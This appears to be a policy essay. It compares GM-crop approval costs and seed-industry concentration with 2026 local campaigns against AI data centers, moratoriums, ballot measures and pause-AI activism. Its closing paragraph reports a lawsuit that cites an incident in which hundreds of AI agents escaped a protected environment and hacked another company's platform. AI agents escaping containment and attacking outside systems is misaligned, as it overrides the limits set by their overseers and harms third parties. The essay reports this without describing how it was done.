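In 2007, Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes, Julian Alston and Kent Bradford, researchers at the Universities of Missouri and California, published the main academic estimate of the cost of regulatory approval, which was between $6 million and $15 million for a maize trait. They examined applications from the previous ten years and interviewed people who had worked on them, although the developers supplied much of the data. According to ISAAA's *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (2007), the estimate left out safety tests done before the formal process and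 income lost to delay, so the full cost was higher.

*A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) lists these estimates by country. The cost range for a weedkiller-tolerant maize is almost identical in the United States, Argentina, Japan and the Philippines, which suggests that a company pays for most of the tests once and submits the results to each government. Local approval of a single product could be far cheaper. Estimates for insect-resistant cotton were about $2 million in India and $90,000 for a private company in China.

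The industry's estimates are larger. CropLife International, a trade association of the biggest developers, commissioned a 2011 study from the consultancy Phillips McDougall. Six companies reported that a new trait cost $136 million on average, including $35.1 million (26%) for regulation. This covered permission to grow the crop in two countries and to import it into at least five. ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* puts the average time from the start of research to sale at 13.1 years. The registration stage lengthened from 3.7 years for traits introduced before 2002 to an estimated 5.5 years.

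A second consultancy, AgbioInvestor, repeated the study for CropLife in 2022 with the four large developers that remained after the mergers. AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration* reports that the cost of bringing a trait to market had fallen by $21 million, to about $115 million, but the time required had risen to 16.5 years. According to AgroPages, the regulatory phase took 37.6% of the money and 51.1% of the time. The regulatory cost was therefore about $43 million. American consumer prices rose by more than a quarter between the two studies, so the regulatory cost hardly changed in real terms, while the total time grew by more than three years.

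Companies that want lighter regulation have a reason to report high costs, and it is often unclear which tests a careful developer would have done anyway. CropLife Australia (2011) used the first industry study to ask governments to reconsider their requirements. Other researchers interviewed seed executives, some of whom put regulatory costs at $15 million to $30 million and others at $100 million.

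None of these studies measures how much of the cost is due to opposition. American developers did bear some of the costs of Europe's strictness, because farmers could lose an export market if developers sold a modified corn that Europe had not approved for import. But the OECD's *Structural changes in the seed industry* cites an estimate that approval took about 2,500 days in the United States and 1,800 in the European Union. The two processes are not directly comparable, but the figures do not suggest that approval was quick where opposition was weak.

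### How a fixed cost rules out products

Suppose two companies each develop a corn trait and must spend $35 million to get it approved. Both charge farmers $10 an acre, sell the trait for ten years and keep 30% of sales after every cost except approval. The large company sells enough seed to plant 30 million acres a year, and the small one enough for 1 million. Suppose also that there is a trait for a vegetable that farmers grow on only 300,000 acres, and that all of them buy it.

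| | Large company, corn | Small company, corn | Any company, vegetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales over ten years | $3 billion | $100 million | $30 million |
| Approval cost as a share of sales | 1.2% | 35% | 117% |
| Profit before approval cost | $900 million | $30 million | $9 million |
| Profit if approval costs $35 million | $865 million | −$5 million | −$26 million |
| Profit if approval costs $6 million | $894 million | $24 million | $3 million |

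The approval cost matters little to the large company, but it makes the small company's trait not worth developing. A trait needs about $117 million in sales to cover a $35 million approval, which at this price means planting 1.2 million acres every year. The last row shows how much these results depend on the disputed estimates, since all three products are worth developing at the low end of the academic range.

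The small company could instead license its trait to the large one. Farmers would still get the trait, but the small company would not become an independent competitor. Licensing would not help the vegetable trait, because even the largest company would lose money on it. A fixed cost is therefore more certain to exclude products with small markets than to exclude small companies. The rules gave small developers no general exemption, unlike AI bills that apply only above a certain size.

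If a company has spent $72 million on research, a 40-month delay in approval adds about $21 million to its costs at 8% interest. A large company can cover this from sales of older products, but a new one has to raise the money from investors. Phillips and Williams describe a study of crops in the Philippines in which quadrupling the direct cost of approval reduced a crop's total benefits by only 1% to 7%. A one-year delay reduced them by 12% for an insect-resistant rice and 36% for a virus-resistant tomato.

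GM farming fits this pattern. In 2012, nearly all GM crops were soybeans, corn, cotton or canola, with small areas of sugar beet, papaya and squash. The OECD cites research showing that high regulatory costs discouraged work on specialty crops such as fruit and vegetables. Small countries had a similar problem. Phillips and Williams assume that a company earns $10 a hectare from a corn trait, and find at least 40 corn-growing countries where it would be unlikely to recover even the lowest probable cost of approval within ten years. They add that regulators had explicitly rejected few if any products on safety grounds, and that companies had often not applied. Subramaniam and Reed also examine products that passed American review and then failed in the market, so approval was not the only obstacle.

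Public breeders at universities and government institutes often develop crops with markets too small to interest companies, so they have no large sales to cover approval costs. MacDonald and colleagues counted U.S. certificates that give breeders exclusive rights to new varieties. Between 2001 and 2021, public institutions received about 33% of the certificates for crops that are mostly not genetically modified (GM), such as wheat and oats, but only 4% of those for mostly GM crops.

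Approval costs did not cause most of this gap. Public institutes supplied 16% of American cotton seed in the early 1970s and 1% by 1992, four years before GM cotton went on sale. Companies had taken over because breeding had become more profitable, partly through stronger legal rights to new varieties. Approval costs made it harder for public breeders to return to these crops with traits of their own.

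### Companies that wanted regulation

Large companies had reasons to welcome some regulation. The *New York Times* reported in 2001 that four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George H. W. Bush in late 1986 to ask for regulation of GM crops, years before the company had any to sell. Opponents had already used the courts to delay the first outdoor test of a GM bacterium, and the executives wanted government approval to reassure the public.

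Monsanto may also have expected regulation to raise smaller rivals' costs more than its own. Henry Miller, who led the biotechnology office of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), later accused large agricultural companies of seeking unnecessary rules for this reason. The record supports the first motive better. In 1992 the FDA decided to treat most GM foods like other foods and to make consultation before sale voluntary. The industry welcomed this policy, although a stricter one would have done more to keep small rivals out. CropLife's later campaign against regulatory costs is also evidence against Miller's theory, at least regarding what the companies wanted by then.

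In Europe, pesticide makers had the most to gain from restrictions on GM crops. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman argued in 2004 that European companies were strong in farm chemicals but behind their American rivals in crop biotechnology. Insect-resistant plants need less insecticide, and farmers who grow plants that tolerate Monsanto's weedkiller buy less of other brands. Restrictions therefore protected European companies' chemical sales, so the companies had little reason to fight them.

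The OECD describes the same incentive more generally. A chemical company gains from a trait that makes farmers use more of its product, but it may hold back a trait that replaces the product. Graff and Zilberman's argument is therefore a plausible explanation of why European industry did not resist harder. It explains the European moratorium much less well, because the moratorium began with campaigners, supermarkets and national governments. The moratorium also hurt European chemical companies. France, for example, first recommended an insect-resistant maize from Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss pesticide maker, and then refused to let farmers grow it. Some chemical companies responded to the threat from GM seeds by buying seed companies, which increased concentration.

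### Patents, research and chemicals

Patents gave companies a reason to buy seed businesses well before approval became slow. The US Supreme Court allowed patents on modified organisms in 1980, and a 1985 patent office ruling extended them to plants. A patent stops farmers from saving patented seed to replant and rival breeders from using it without a license. *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power* (Fuglie and MacDonald, 2023) identifies the expansion of these rights as one of the main causes of the industry's restructuring. By 2009, American farmers planted 95% of their soybean land and 81% of their corn land with seed containing traits that Monsanto owned or licensed.

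Stronger patents do not always lead to mergers, because they also make licensing safer. A company that shares an invention can sue anyone who copies it. In 2009, about 60% of American seeds with several GM traits combined traits from more than one company. The OECD compares the seed industry with the American semiconductor industry, where stronger patents helped small design firms enter the market but also led large firms to build up patents to use against one another.

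Approval rules can prolong the advantage a patent gives. A trait needs current approval wherever farmers grow it, and often wherever buyers import the crop, and the patent holder normally pays to maintain these approvals. If it stops paying when the patent expires, competitors cannot sell a cheap copy until somebody else takes over the cost. MacDonald and colleagues were unsure whether generic traits would reach the market. Patents and regulation therefore partly overlap as explanations for the industry's concentration, even though patents came first.

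Research costs explain the rise in concentration better than approval costs do. If a cost stays the same while a market grows, more companies should be able to afford it. Annual sales of American corn seed grew from $2.1 billion in 2000–2003 to $8.5 billion in 2016–2017. A $35 million approval would have equaled 1.7% of annual sales in the first period, and a $43 million approval would have equaled 0.5% in the second. The market nevertheless became more concentrated. The OECD concludes that regulatory costs may keep concentration higher than it would otherwise be, but that they don't necessarily explain why it increased.

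Companies choose how much to spend on research, and a larger market gives them a reason to spend more. If each tries to win the market with a better product, research budgets grow along with sales, so a larger market is no easier for newcomers to enter. The seven largest seed companies and the businesses they absorbed spent less than $2 billion on crop research in 1990 and more than $7 billion in 2014. A 2011 survey asked executives at nine seed companies to rank the causes of consolidation. Most named the cost of plant breeding research as a key cause, even at vegetable seed companies that did not use GM technology. They also ranked regulation as relevant.

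The mergers of 2015 to 2018 mostly joined a company strong in seeds with one strong in chemicals. Monsanto and DuPont earned about 70% of their farm revenue from seeds and traits, while Bayer and Dow earned nearly 80% of theirs from chemicals. A combined company can design a seed and a weedkiller to work together and sell both through the same dealers. Bayer also wanted Monsanto's software for advising farmers, and ChemChina's purchase of Syngenta served China's interest in its food supply. None of these reasons depends on the cost of approving a trait.

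### Merger control

Competition authorities could have stopped the three mergers, but approved them after requiring the companies to sell parts of their businesses. MacDonald and colleagues cite research showing that American authorities usually opposed mergers that left one or two competitors in a market, but were less likely to oppose those that reduced the number from six to five or from four to three.

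Cotton shows how much antitrust decisions mattered. In 1998 the US Justice Department blocked a merger between Monsanto and Delta & Pine Land, the leading cotton seed company. The department allowed Monsanto to buy the company in 2007, but required it to sell other cotton businesses and to let seed companies combine its traits with those of competitors. Americot, a small company that acquired some of Monsanto's breeding programs, grew from almost nothing to 27% of the market in 2018–2020. Farmers came to plant about 35% of cotton land with seeds that combined traits from different companies. Cotton seed companies faced the same kind of approval process as corn seed companies, but the cotton market's leader was less dominant at the end of this period than at the start.

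Merger control determines which proposed mergers go through. It can explain why concentration lasted, and perhaps why it went as far as it did, but the pressure to merge had other causes.

### Markets without modified crops

If approval costs were the main cause of concentration, markets with GM crops should be much more concentrated than those without. The OECD tested this with 2016 data on 91 markets, each for one crop in one country. Its concentration index adds the squares of companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. After allowing for differences between crops and countries, markets with GM seed scored about 400 to 500 points higher, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

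Several of the most concentrated markets had no GM crops. The index for corn seed was 4,688 in Denmark and 4,331 in Greece, compared with 2,614 in the United States. Two companies had about 90% of the German sugar beet seed market. The four largest owners held between 73% and 95% of the recent breeding rights for each of the four European vegetable crops the OECD examined. But the corn seed markets in France (1,468) and Germany (1,735) were less concentrated than the one in the United States.

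These comparisons measure concentration in seed markets, but developers pay for the approval of traits, and trait markets are more concentrated. In Canadian canola, the concentration index was almost 4,900 for weedkiller-tolerance traits in 2014 and about 3,500 for seed in 2017. Approval costs probably helped keep the number of trait developers small, but patents protect the same traits, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

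Other farm industries consolidated without a comparable campaign against their technology. In 2019 the four largest American meatpackers slaughtered 85% of steers and heifers, mainly because large plants had lower costs. Animal breeding is a closer comparison because it depends more on research. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Rising Concentration in Agricultural Input Industries Influences New Farm Technologies* reports that companies in both crop seed and animal breeding sought larger markets partly to spread the fixed cost of getting biotechnology approved. Another motive for growth was to acquire new technology.

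Pesticides are an even closer comparison because the same companies make them. The top four companies account for 62% of global pesticide sales, according to Farm Action, a larger share than in seed. *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M as regulatory burden lengthens development* (Bueno, 2026) reports an AgbioInvestor study for CropLife that puts the cost of developing a new pesticide at $307 million, more than twice the latest estimate for a GM trait. Environmental campaigns influenced pesticide law too, but most governments routinely test pesticides because they are designed to kill living things, and much of that expense would remain even if nobody campaigned against them.

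## Local campaigns against AI data centers

Local campaigns against data centers are the most successful part of the opposition to AI in the United States. They have stopped projects worth tens of billions of dollars, won nearly every local vote on the subject in 2026 and helped bring about a statewide moratorium in New York. Like campaigns against nuclear plants, they contest the permits a builder needs for a particular site. The rules they have won cover electricity, water, noise and land, but almost never the behavior of AI models. There is little sign so far that these campaigns have strengthened or displaced safety oversight.

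### How a campaign stops a project

A large data center needs land, water and electricity, and a public body usually has some control over each. So opponents look for an approval that the developer still needs.

Zoning is often the easiest place for a campaign to start. Many sites are farmland, so the developer must ask the local council to rezone them for industry, and the council usually holds a public hearing before it votes. The council can refuse, or adopt a moratorium while it writes new rules. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for campaigners, recommends that a moratorium last at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. Groton, Connecticut, began with a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500.

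A local government's refusal does not always stop a data center. Saline, Michigan, rejected a $16 billion project, but construction began within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The developer had sued over the refusal to rezone the land, and the township settled because it could not afford a long case.

Opponents of Project Blue, a proposed data center near Tucson, Arizona, had leverage because the project needed the city's recycled water for cooling. The city would supply the water only if it annexed the site, and in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexation. The developer then switched to a cooling system that needs much less water and continued with the project on the same site, outside the city limits.

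Electricity disputes go to state commissions, which set utilities' rates and often let consumer groups take part as intervenors. AI Now Institute notes that the utility AEP Ohio had a moratorium on new data center connections until July 2025. Ohio's regulators then approved a rate that makes large new data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests for connections fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests many of the proposed data centers were speculative.

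Residents can also overrule or replace their officials. In many places a petition can put a zoning decision to a public vote or force a recall election, in which voters decide whether to remove an official before their term ends. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) tracks several recalls that followed decisions about data centers. A few opponents have used violence. In April 2026 someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis council member who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026).

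### A campaign in Port Washington, Wisconsin

Port Washington is a city of about 13,000 people on Lake Michigan, north of Milwaukee. In 2025 the developer Vantage proposed a data center campus on farmland there, and the city council approved an agreement with the company that summer. In October, OpenAI and Oracle announced they would use the campus, which would cost more than $15 billion and need close to a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

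The city planned to support the project through tax increment financing. Under this arrangement, a city pays for roads, pipes and other improvements, or reimburses the developer for them. It recovers the money from the additional property tax the project generates, which does not reach the general budget until the costs are repaid. Supporters argue that the project pays for itself, while opponents object that officials can commit very large sums without asking voters.

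Great Lakes Neighbors United, a residents' group, had little chance of undoing a signed agreement, so it collected about 1,000 signatures for an ordinance requiring voters to approve any future tax increment district worth more than $10 million. Under Wisconsin law, a council that receives a valid petition must either adopt the proposed ordinance or put it to voters. On April 7, 2026, 66% of voters supported the ordinance, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026), which called the measure the first of its kind.

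The ordinance did not stop the Vantage campus, which was already under construction. The group had organized too late to use the council's approval as leverage, and it won a veto over the next project instead. Campaigners elsewhere have learned to start sooner. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), from the research group Data Center Watch, reports that local and state governments increasingly restrict data centers before a developer has proposed one. In September 2026 even Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than any other county, voted to pause new applications, according to the trade publication DCD.

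### How much opponents have blocked

Seven in ten Americans oppose having a data center near their home, according to a June 2026 Heatmap Pro poll reported by Fortune. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohio residents favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. Few people name AI as their most important issue, but when a data center is proposed nearby, residents can attend a hearing and hold a specific official responsible.

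By July 2026, local governments had adopted more than 100 moratoriums, and legislators in more than 30 states had filed over 300 bills on data centers, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026).

| Period | Source | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
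| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The first three rows come from Fortune, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The last row comes from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

The two organizations count different things, so the table does not show that opposition declined during 2026. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, leaves out projects that were only delayed. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae counted seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025, so cancellations more than doubled in a year. Data Center Watch's count did fall between the first and second quarters, when many state legislatures finish their sessions.

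All of these figures probably overstate lost investment. They use the developers' announced budgets, and some projects would never have found customers or electricity. Delayed projects may still open. Data Center Watch also sells its full reports to companies worried about political risk, which gives it some reason to count generously. Relae's count is stricter, but it attributes all 16 cancellations to community opposition. Local governments formally denied seven of those projects and stopped four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Opponents can take clear credit for the first 11, but the developers that withdrew may also have lost their financing or found cheaper sites.

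### The ballot measures of 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose to limit development in 40 of them. Some reports give 46 of 47 because they include six votes from earlier in the year. News coverage also gives a figure of 13 states, which covers all measures during 2026, including three that voters were due to decide in December. No state had a statewide measure. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution to ban data centers above 25 megawatts did not get the 413,487 signatures it needed by July, according to Montminy.

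Ohio had 21 of the 41 ballot measures on data centers. Defiance, Sunbury and two other towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 homes, and five more towns banned data centers outright. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists the measures by type for Ballotpedia, a website that records American elections.

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
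|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Ban large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Introduce zoning where there was none | 2 | Approved |
| Require a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Express opposition, without binding effect | 2 | Approved |
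| Express support, without binding effect | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezone land or permit data centers on it | 5 | Rejected |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | Rejected |

The single exception was the review requirement, in Harwood, North Dakota.

These results do not mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way, because most of the votes took place where opponents were already organized. In September, Byrne (2026) found in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* that citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled. Still, the margin is hard to explain by selection alone. Supporters of development lost all 13 of the November contests in which a "yes" vote would have supported or allowed it.

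### New York's moratorium

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026. The bill would impose a one-year pause on state permits for new data centers that need 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on it but signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, which made New York the first state with a moratorium. By then, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts that joined the queue in 2025.

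Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains the order's terms. It covers data centers that use or could use 50 megawatts or more, and tells the state's environmental agency to stop processing applications for discretionary permits, the kind that officials can refuse on their own judgment. It has several exceptions:

- applications that the agency had declared complete before July 14
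- routine permits that officials must grant if an applicant meets fixed conditions
- permits from local governments
- facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care

A company can also avoid the order by building a smaller data center. The law firm Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they can bring a project below 50 megawatts.

The order keeps the moratorium in place until the state's utility department finishes a study of how data centers affect energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. The moratorium could therefore last longer than the one year that news reports and the governor's office describe. State agencies must also design a fund through which developers would pay for public services, and consider requiring developers to contribute to the grid and to new clean power.

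Nothing in Davis Polk's summary concerns the testing, release or behavior of AI models, and campaigners had not asked for rules on these. The environmental law group Earthjustice (2026) wanted data centers to pay for their own energy and to stop adding to pollution and household bills. The order closely matches those demands and came less than six weeks after the legislature's vote, so organized pressure very likely influenced it.

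An executive order binds the agencies a governor controls, but the same governor or a successor can withdraw it. A statute would be harder to reverse, and the legislature's bill would also reach smaller data centers, require new electricity and water rates for them and protect the workers who build them. Anna Kelles, the bill's Assembly sponsor, called the order a step in the right direction in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that the bill was still on its way to the governor in early December.

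Maine nearly became the first state to adopt a moratorium on data centers. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill but said she would have signed it if it had exempted one data center that already had approval, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. In November, voters in three Maine towns adopted their own moratoriums.

### A national moratorium, and opposition in Europe

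In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause construction nationwide. Unlike New York's order, the bill is partly a response to the dangers of AI itself. *Pausing isn't policy*, an Asterisk essay opposing the bill, says it tries to address safety risks, job losses and utility costs together, along with requirements for union labor, and argues that combining so many problems makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. Congress has not passed the bill, though several leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium in November.

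The union requirement reflects a division among workers. Construction unions often support data centers because electricians, pipefitters and laborers may work on a large campus for years. Unions of writers, nurses and office staff have more to fear from the AI that data centers run. A finished data center employs few people, so the local jobs are mostly temporary. To keep the construction unions' support, New York's order directs officials to include local wages, hiring and apprenticeships in their plans for developers.

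European opponents have used similar methods for longer. The council of the Dutch town of Zeewolde approved a very large Meta data center in 2021, but a local party that opposed it won the next election, and Meta gave up the plan in 2022. The Dutch government then limited the largest data centers to a few areas. In Ireland, concern about electricity shortages led the grid operator to stop offering most new data center connections around Dublin. Neither country's restrictions applied to AI models, and both began before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject of protest.

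### Whether local rules displace safety rules

Almost all of the rules that local campaigns against data centers have won concern land, power, water, noise or money. None of the 41 measures on the November ballot concerned how AI models behave, and neither did the seven denials and four zoning bans that Relae counted in the third quarter or the provisions in New York's order.

That is not enough to show displacement. A town council has no authority over a developer in another state and no staff who could examine an AI model, so a zoning vote takes nothing away from safety oversight. Displacement is more likely in state legislatures, because the same committees may handle both data centers and AI safety. More than 300 data center bills in a single year must take up some of the time legislators have for AI.

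New York is the best available test, and it does not support the worry. The state adopted the RAISE Act, a frontier model safety law, in December 2025, seven months before the moratorium. The order assigns its work to environmental, utility and economic development agencies, so it does not take staff away from overseeing models. However, the two subjects are easy to confuse. In September 2026, Hochul announced requirements for transparency, safety and incident reporting. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) presented them as rules for data centers, although they appear to belong to the RAISE Act.

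Critics of moratoria argue that a pause on construction leaves the important decisions about AI untouched. Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution make this case in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) and want governments to hold the companies accountable. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the left and calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut. A moratorium does not require anyone to test a model or report an accident, and when it ends, the companies can build under whatever rules then exist.

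A temporary halt can give opponents bargaining power, even though these critics are right about what a moratorium contains. European governments blocked approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU adopted stricter risk assessments. Campaigners could use a halt in data center construction the same way if they made model testing a condition for resuming it. The Sanders bill moves in that direction, but local campaigns generally do not. A developer can usually satisfy them by paying for its own power, using less water and keeping the site quiet.

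The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026) compares the movement to the Clamshell Alliance, which fought the Seabrook nuclear plant. The two movements use similar tactics, but their effects on safety differ. Stopping a reactor removed the risk of an accident at that site, so local opponents and national safety campaigners wanted the same thing. If a data center is blocked, its neighbors are spared the noise, but the developer can train the same model somewhere else, with any danger it poses.

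### Computing power as a brake

Some supporters of moratoria reply that construction limits improve safety indirectly, because with fewer data centers frontier developers would progress more slowly and governments would have more time to prepare. The guide Debate Arguments sets out this case and traces the demand for a slowdown to the 2023 pause letter. Campaigners who want to pause AI disagree about whether to join local fights on these grounds.

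Asterisk's essay calls this strategy a "double-bank shot", after a billiards shot that must bounce off two cushions, because it regulates buildings to limit computing power, and limits computing power to make AI safer. Each step can fail, because companies can build elsewhere, use existing data centers for training instead of serving customers, or find methods that need less computing. According to the essay, there is no plausible way to stop data centers from spreading.

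If the computing power available for AI doubles every year and opponents permanently stop a tenth of each year's new capacity, the total grows by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 2. An eightfold increase then takes 3.24 years instead of 3, a delay of about three months. The effect is smaller if opponents only delay projects or if developers build replacements elsewhere.

Actual losses may be roughly this large at most. Opponents blocked or stalled $156 billion of projects in 2025, while large technology companies have staked about $1 trillion on data centers, according to Fortune. Many of the stalled projects may still open. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) reported in October that the largest companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects despite state restrictions. A delay of a few months could matter if governments used it to prepare, but a town's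 decision does not oblige them to do so.

A shortage of data center space could also entrench the largest companies. *Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch* (Vincent, 2026) cites figures from the property company CBRE showing that only 1.4% of the space in the main American data center markets was vacant in the first half of 2026. When space is this scarce, a ban on new buildings raises the value of existing ones. The largest companies own many of those, sign long leases and can afford lawyers in dozens of towns at once. A ban would therefore raise costs for smaller AI developers that rent their computing power, although the large companies mostly oppose such bans. So far the evidence shows only that space is scarce, and power shortages may explain more of that than protest does.

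### Where the projects go

A data center can relocate more easily than a mine or a port because its customers can be far away. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* warns that a city or county moratorium may push projects into a neighboring area with weaker protections. The institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. Residents can still face higher utility bills after a project moves, because one utility may serve both places.

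The Purdue University study *Digital Footprints* examines where data centers are located. Two of its researchers, Vasundhara Kaul and Daniel Schiff, discussed it with Grossmann (2026) in *Data center expansion and the AI backlash*. Virginia, California, Oregon, Texas and Washington had the most data centers. Counties with larger non-white populations had significantly more, even after the researchers controlled for population, available land, existing environmental conditions and state tax policy. The results on poverty were less clear. Kaul and Schiff worry that powerful groups tend to pass harms on to people with less power to object.

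The study supports that worry only in part. It compares counties and does not track projects that opponents drove away, so it cannot show that protest in one county caused construction in another. Developers also choose sites for their fiber-optic cables, cheap power and tax breaks, and the study may not control for all of these. Loudoun County, which has the largest cluster of data centers, is among the richest counties in the country. But if the current campaigns succeed mainly in places with money and lawyers, they could strengthen the pattern.

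Market figures show data center construction shifting between regions, but they don't show why. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in construction during the first half of 2026, according to Vincent, who also says that local approval now limits where companies build, as power and fiber already did. Loudoun County's pause cannot explain the change, because the county didn't vote for it until September. A shortage of power in Northern Virginia is at least as plausible an explanation as local opposition.

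Singapore is the clearest example of data center construction moving to another country, though protest had little to do with it. The government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because land and electricity were short, and allowed them again under strict limits in 2022. Developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead, and Johor became one of Asia's fastest-growing data center markets. A national moratorium in the United States could also push construction abroad, since American companies already have large projects in the Persian Gulf.

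Moving a data center weakens rules about buildings much more than rules about models. A town's noise limit applies only within the town, whereas a law that requires a frontier developer to test its models can apply wherever the developer trains them. Moving abroad could still create new dangers, because a foreign government may gain influence over the computers and American inspectors would have more difficulty checking what happens there.

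## Campaigns to pause AI development

Campaigns to pause AI development seek rules about AI models themselves, which local campaigns against data centers almost never do. Far fewer people attend pause protests than data center protests, and no government has adopted a pause. The pause campaigns' clearest results are public promises from politicians and a lawsuit against five companies, on which no court had ruled by mid-November 2026.

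### Demands, methods and results

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and now has chapters in several countries. It wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems. Its members lobby legislators and hold legal, nonviolent protests. StopAI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Police have arrested its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, which began in Britain, wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. It works mostly by meeting politicians.

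About 300 people joined PauseAI's February 2026 protest in London, its largest until then. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project ended. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, so this comparison exaggerates the difference in support, but the pause movement was clearly small.

Small campaign groups can influence politicians. A three-person team at ControlAI persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. In 2025, PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind's London office because Google had released a model before publishing its full safety report, and 60 British legislators later signed a letter making a similar complaint. Neither campaign has led to a British law on frontier models.

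In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major developer paused. Elon Musk, one of the signers, founded a competing AI company that year.

In October 2025 the institute published a statement that went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement attracted a broader political coalition than the 2023 letter, but it did not specify who would enforce the ban.

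A few activists have tried hunger strikes. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter fasted for about a month outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and two men held shorter fasts outside Google DeepMind in London. One of them asked DeepMind's chief executive to promise to stop releasing frontier models if other companies did the same. The strikes drew international news coverage but did not win that promise.

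A bigger surge of attention began inside the industry on September 9, 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk rose sharply over the following days, helped by chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Employees can also apply pressure that outsiders cannot. Pi and colleagues' cases include the staff protests that led Google to end its work on Project Maven, a military program that used AI to analyze drone video.

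The resignation also mobilized opponents of regulation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups amplified claims that safety warnings were a paid influence campaign. Johnston, who runs a group critical of AI companies, concedes that well-funded organizations are promoting concern about AI risk.

### The lawsuit against five AI companies

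On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

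Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident from July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs quote the defendants' executives on the dangers of AI. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and using AI to build more capable AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

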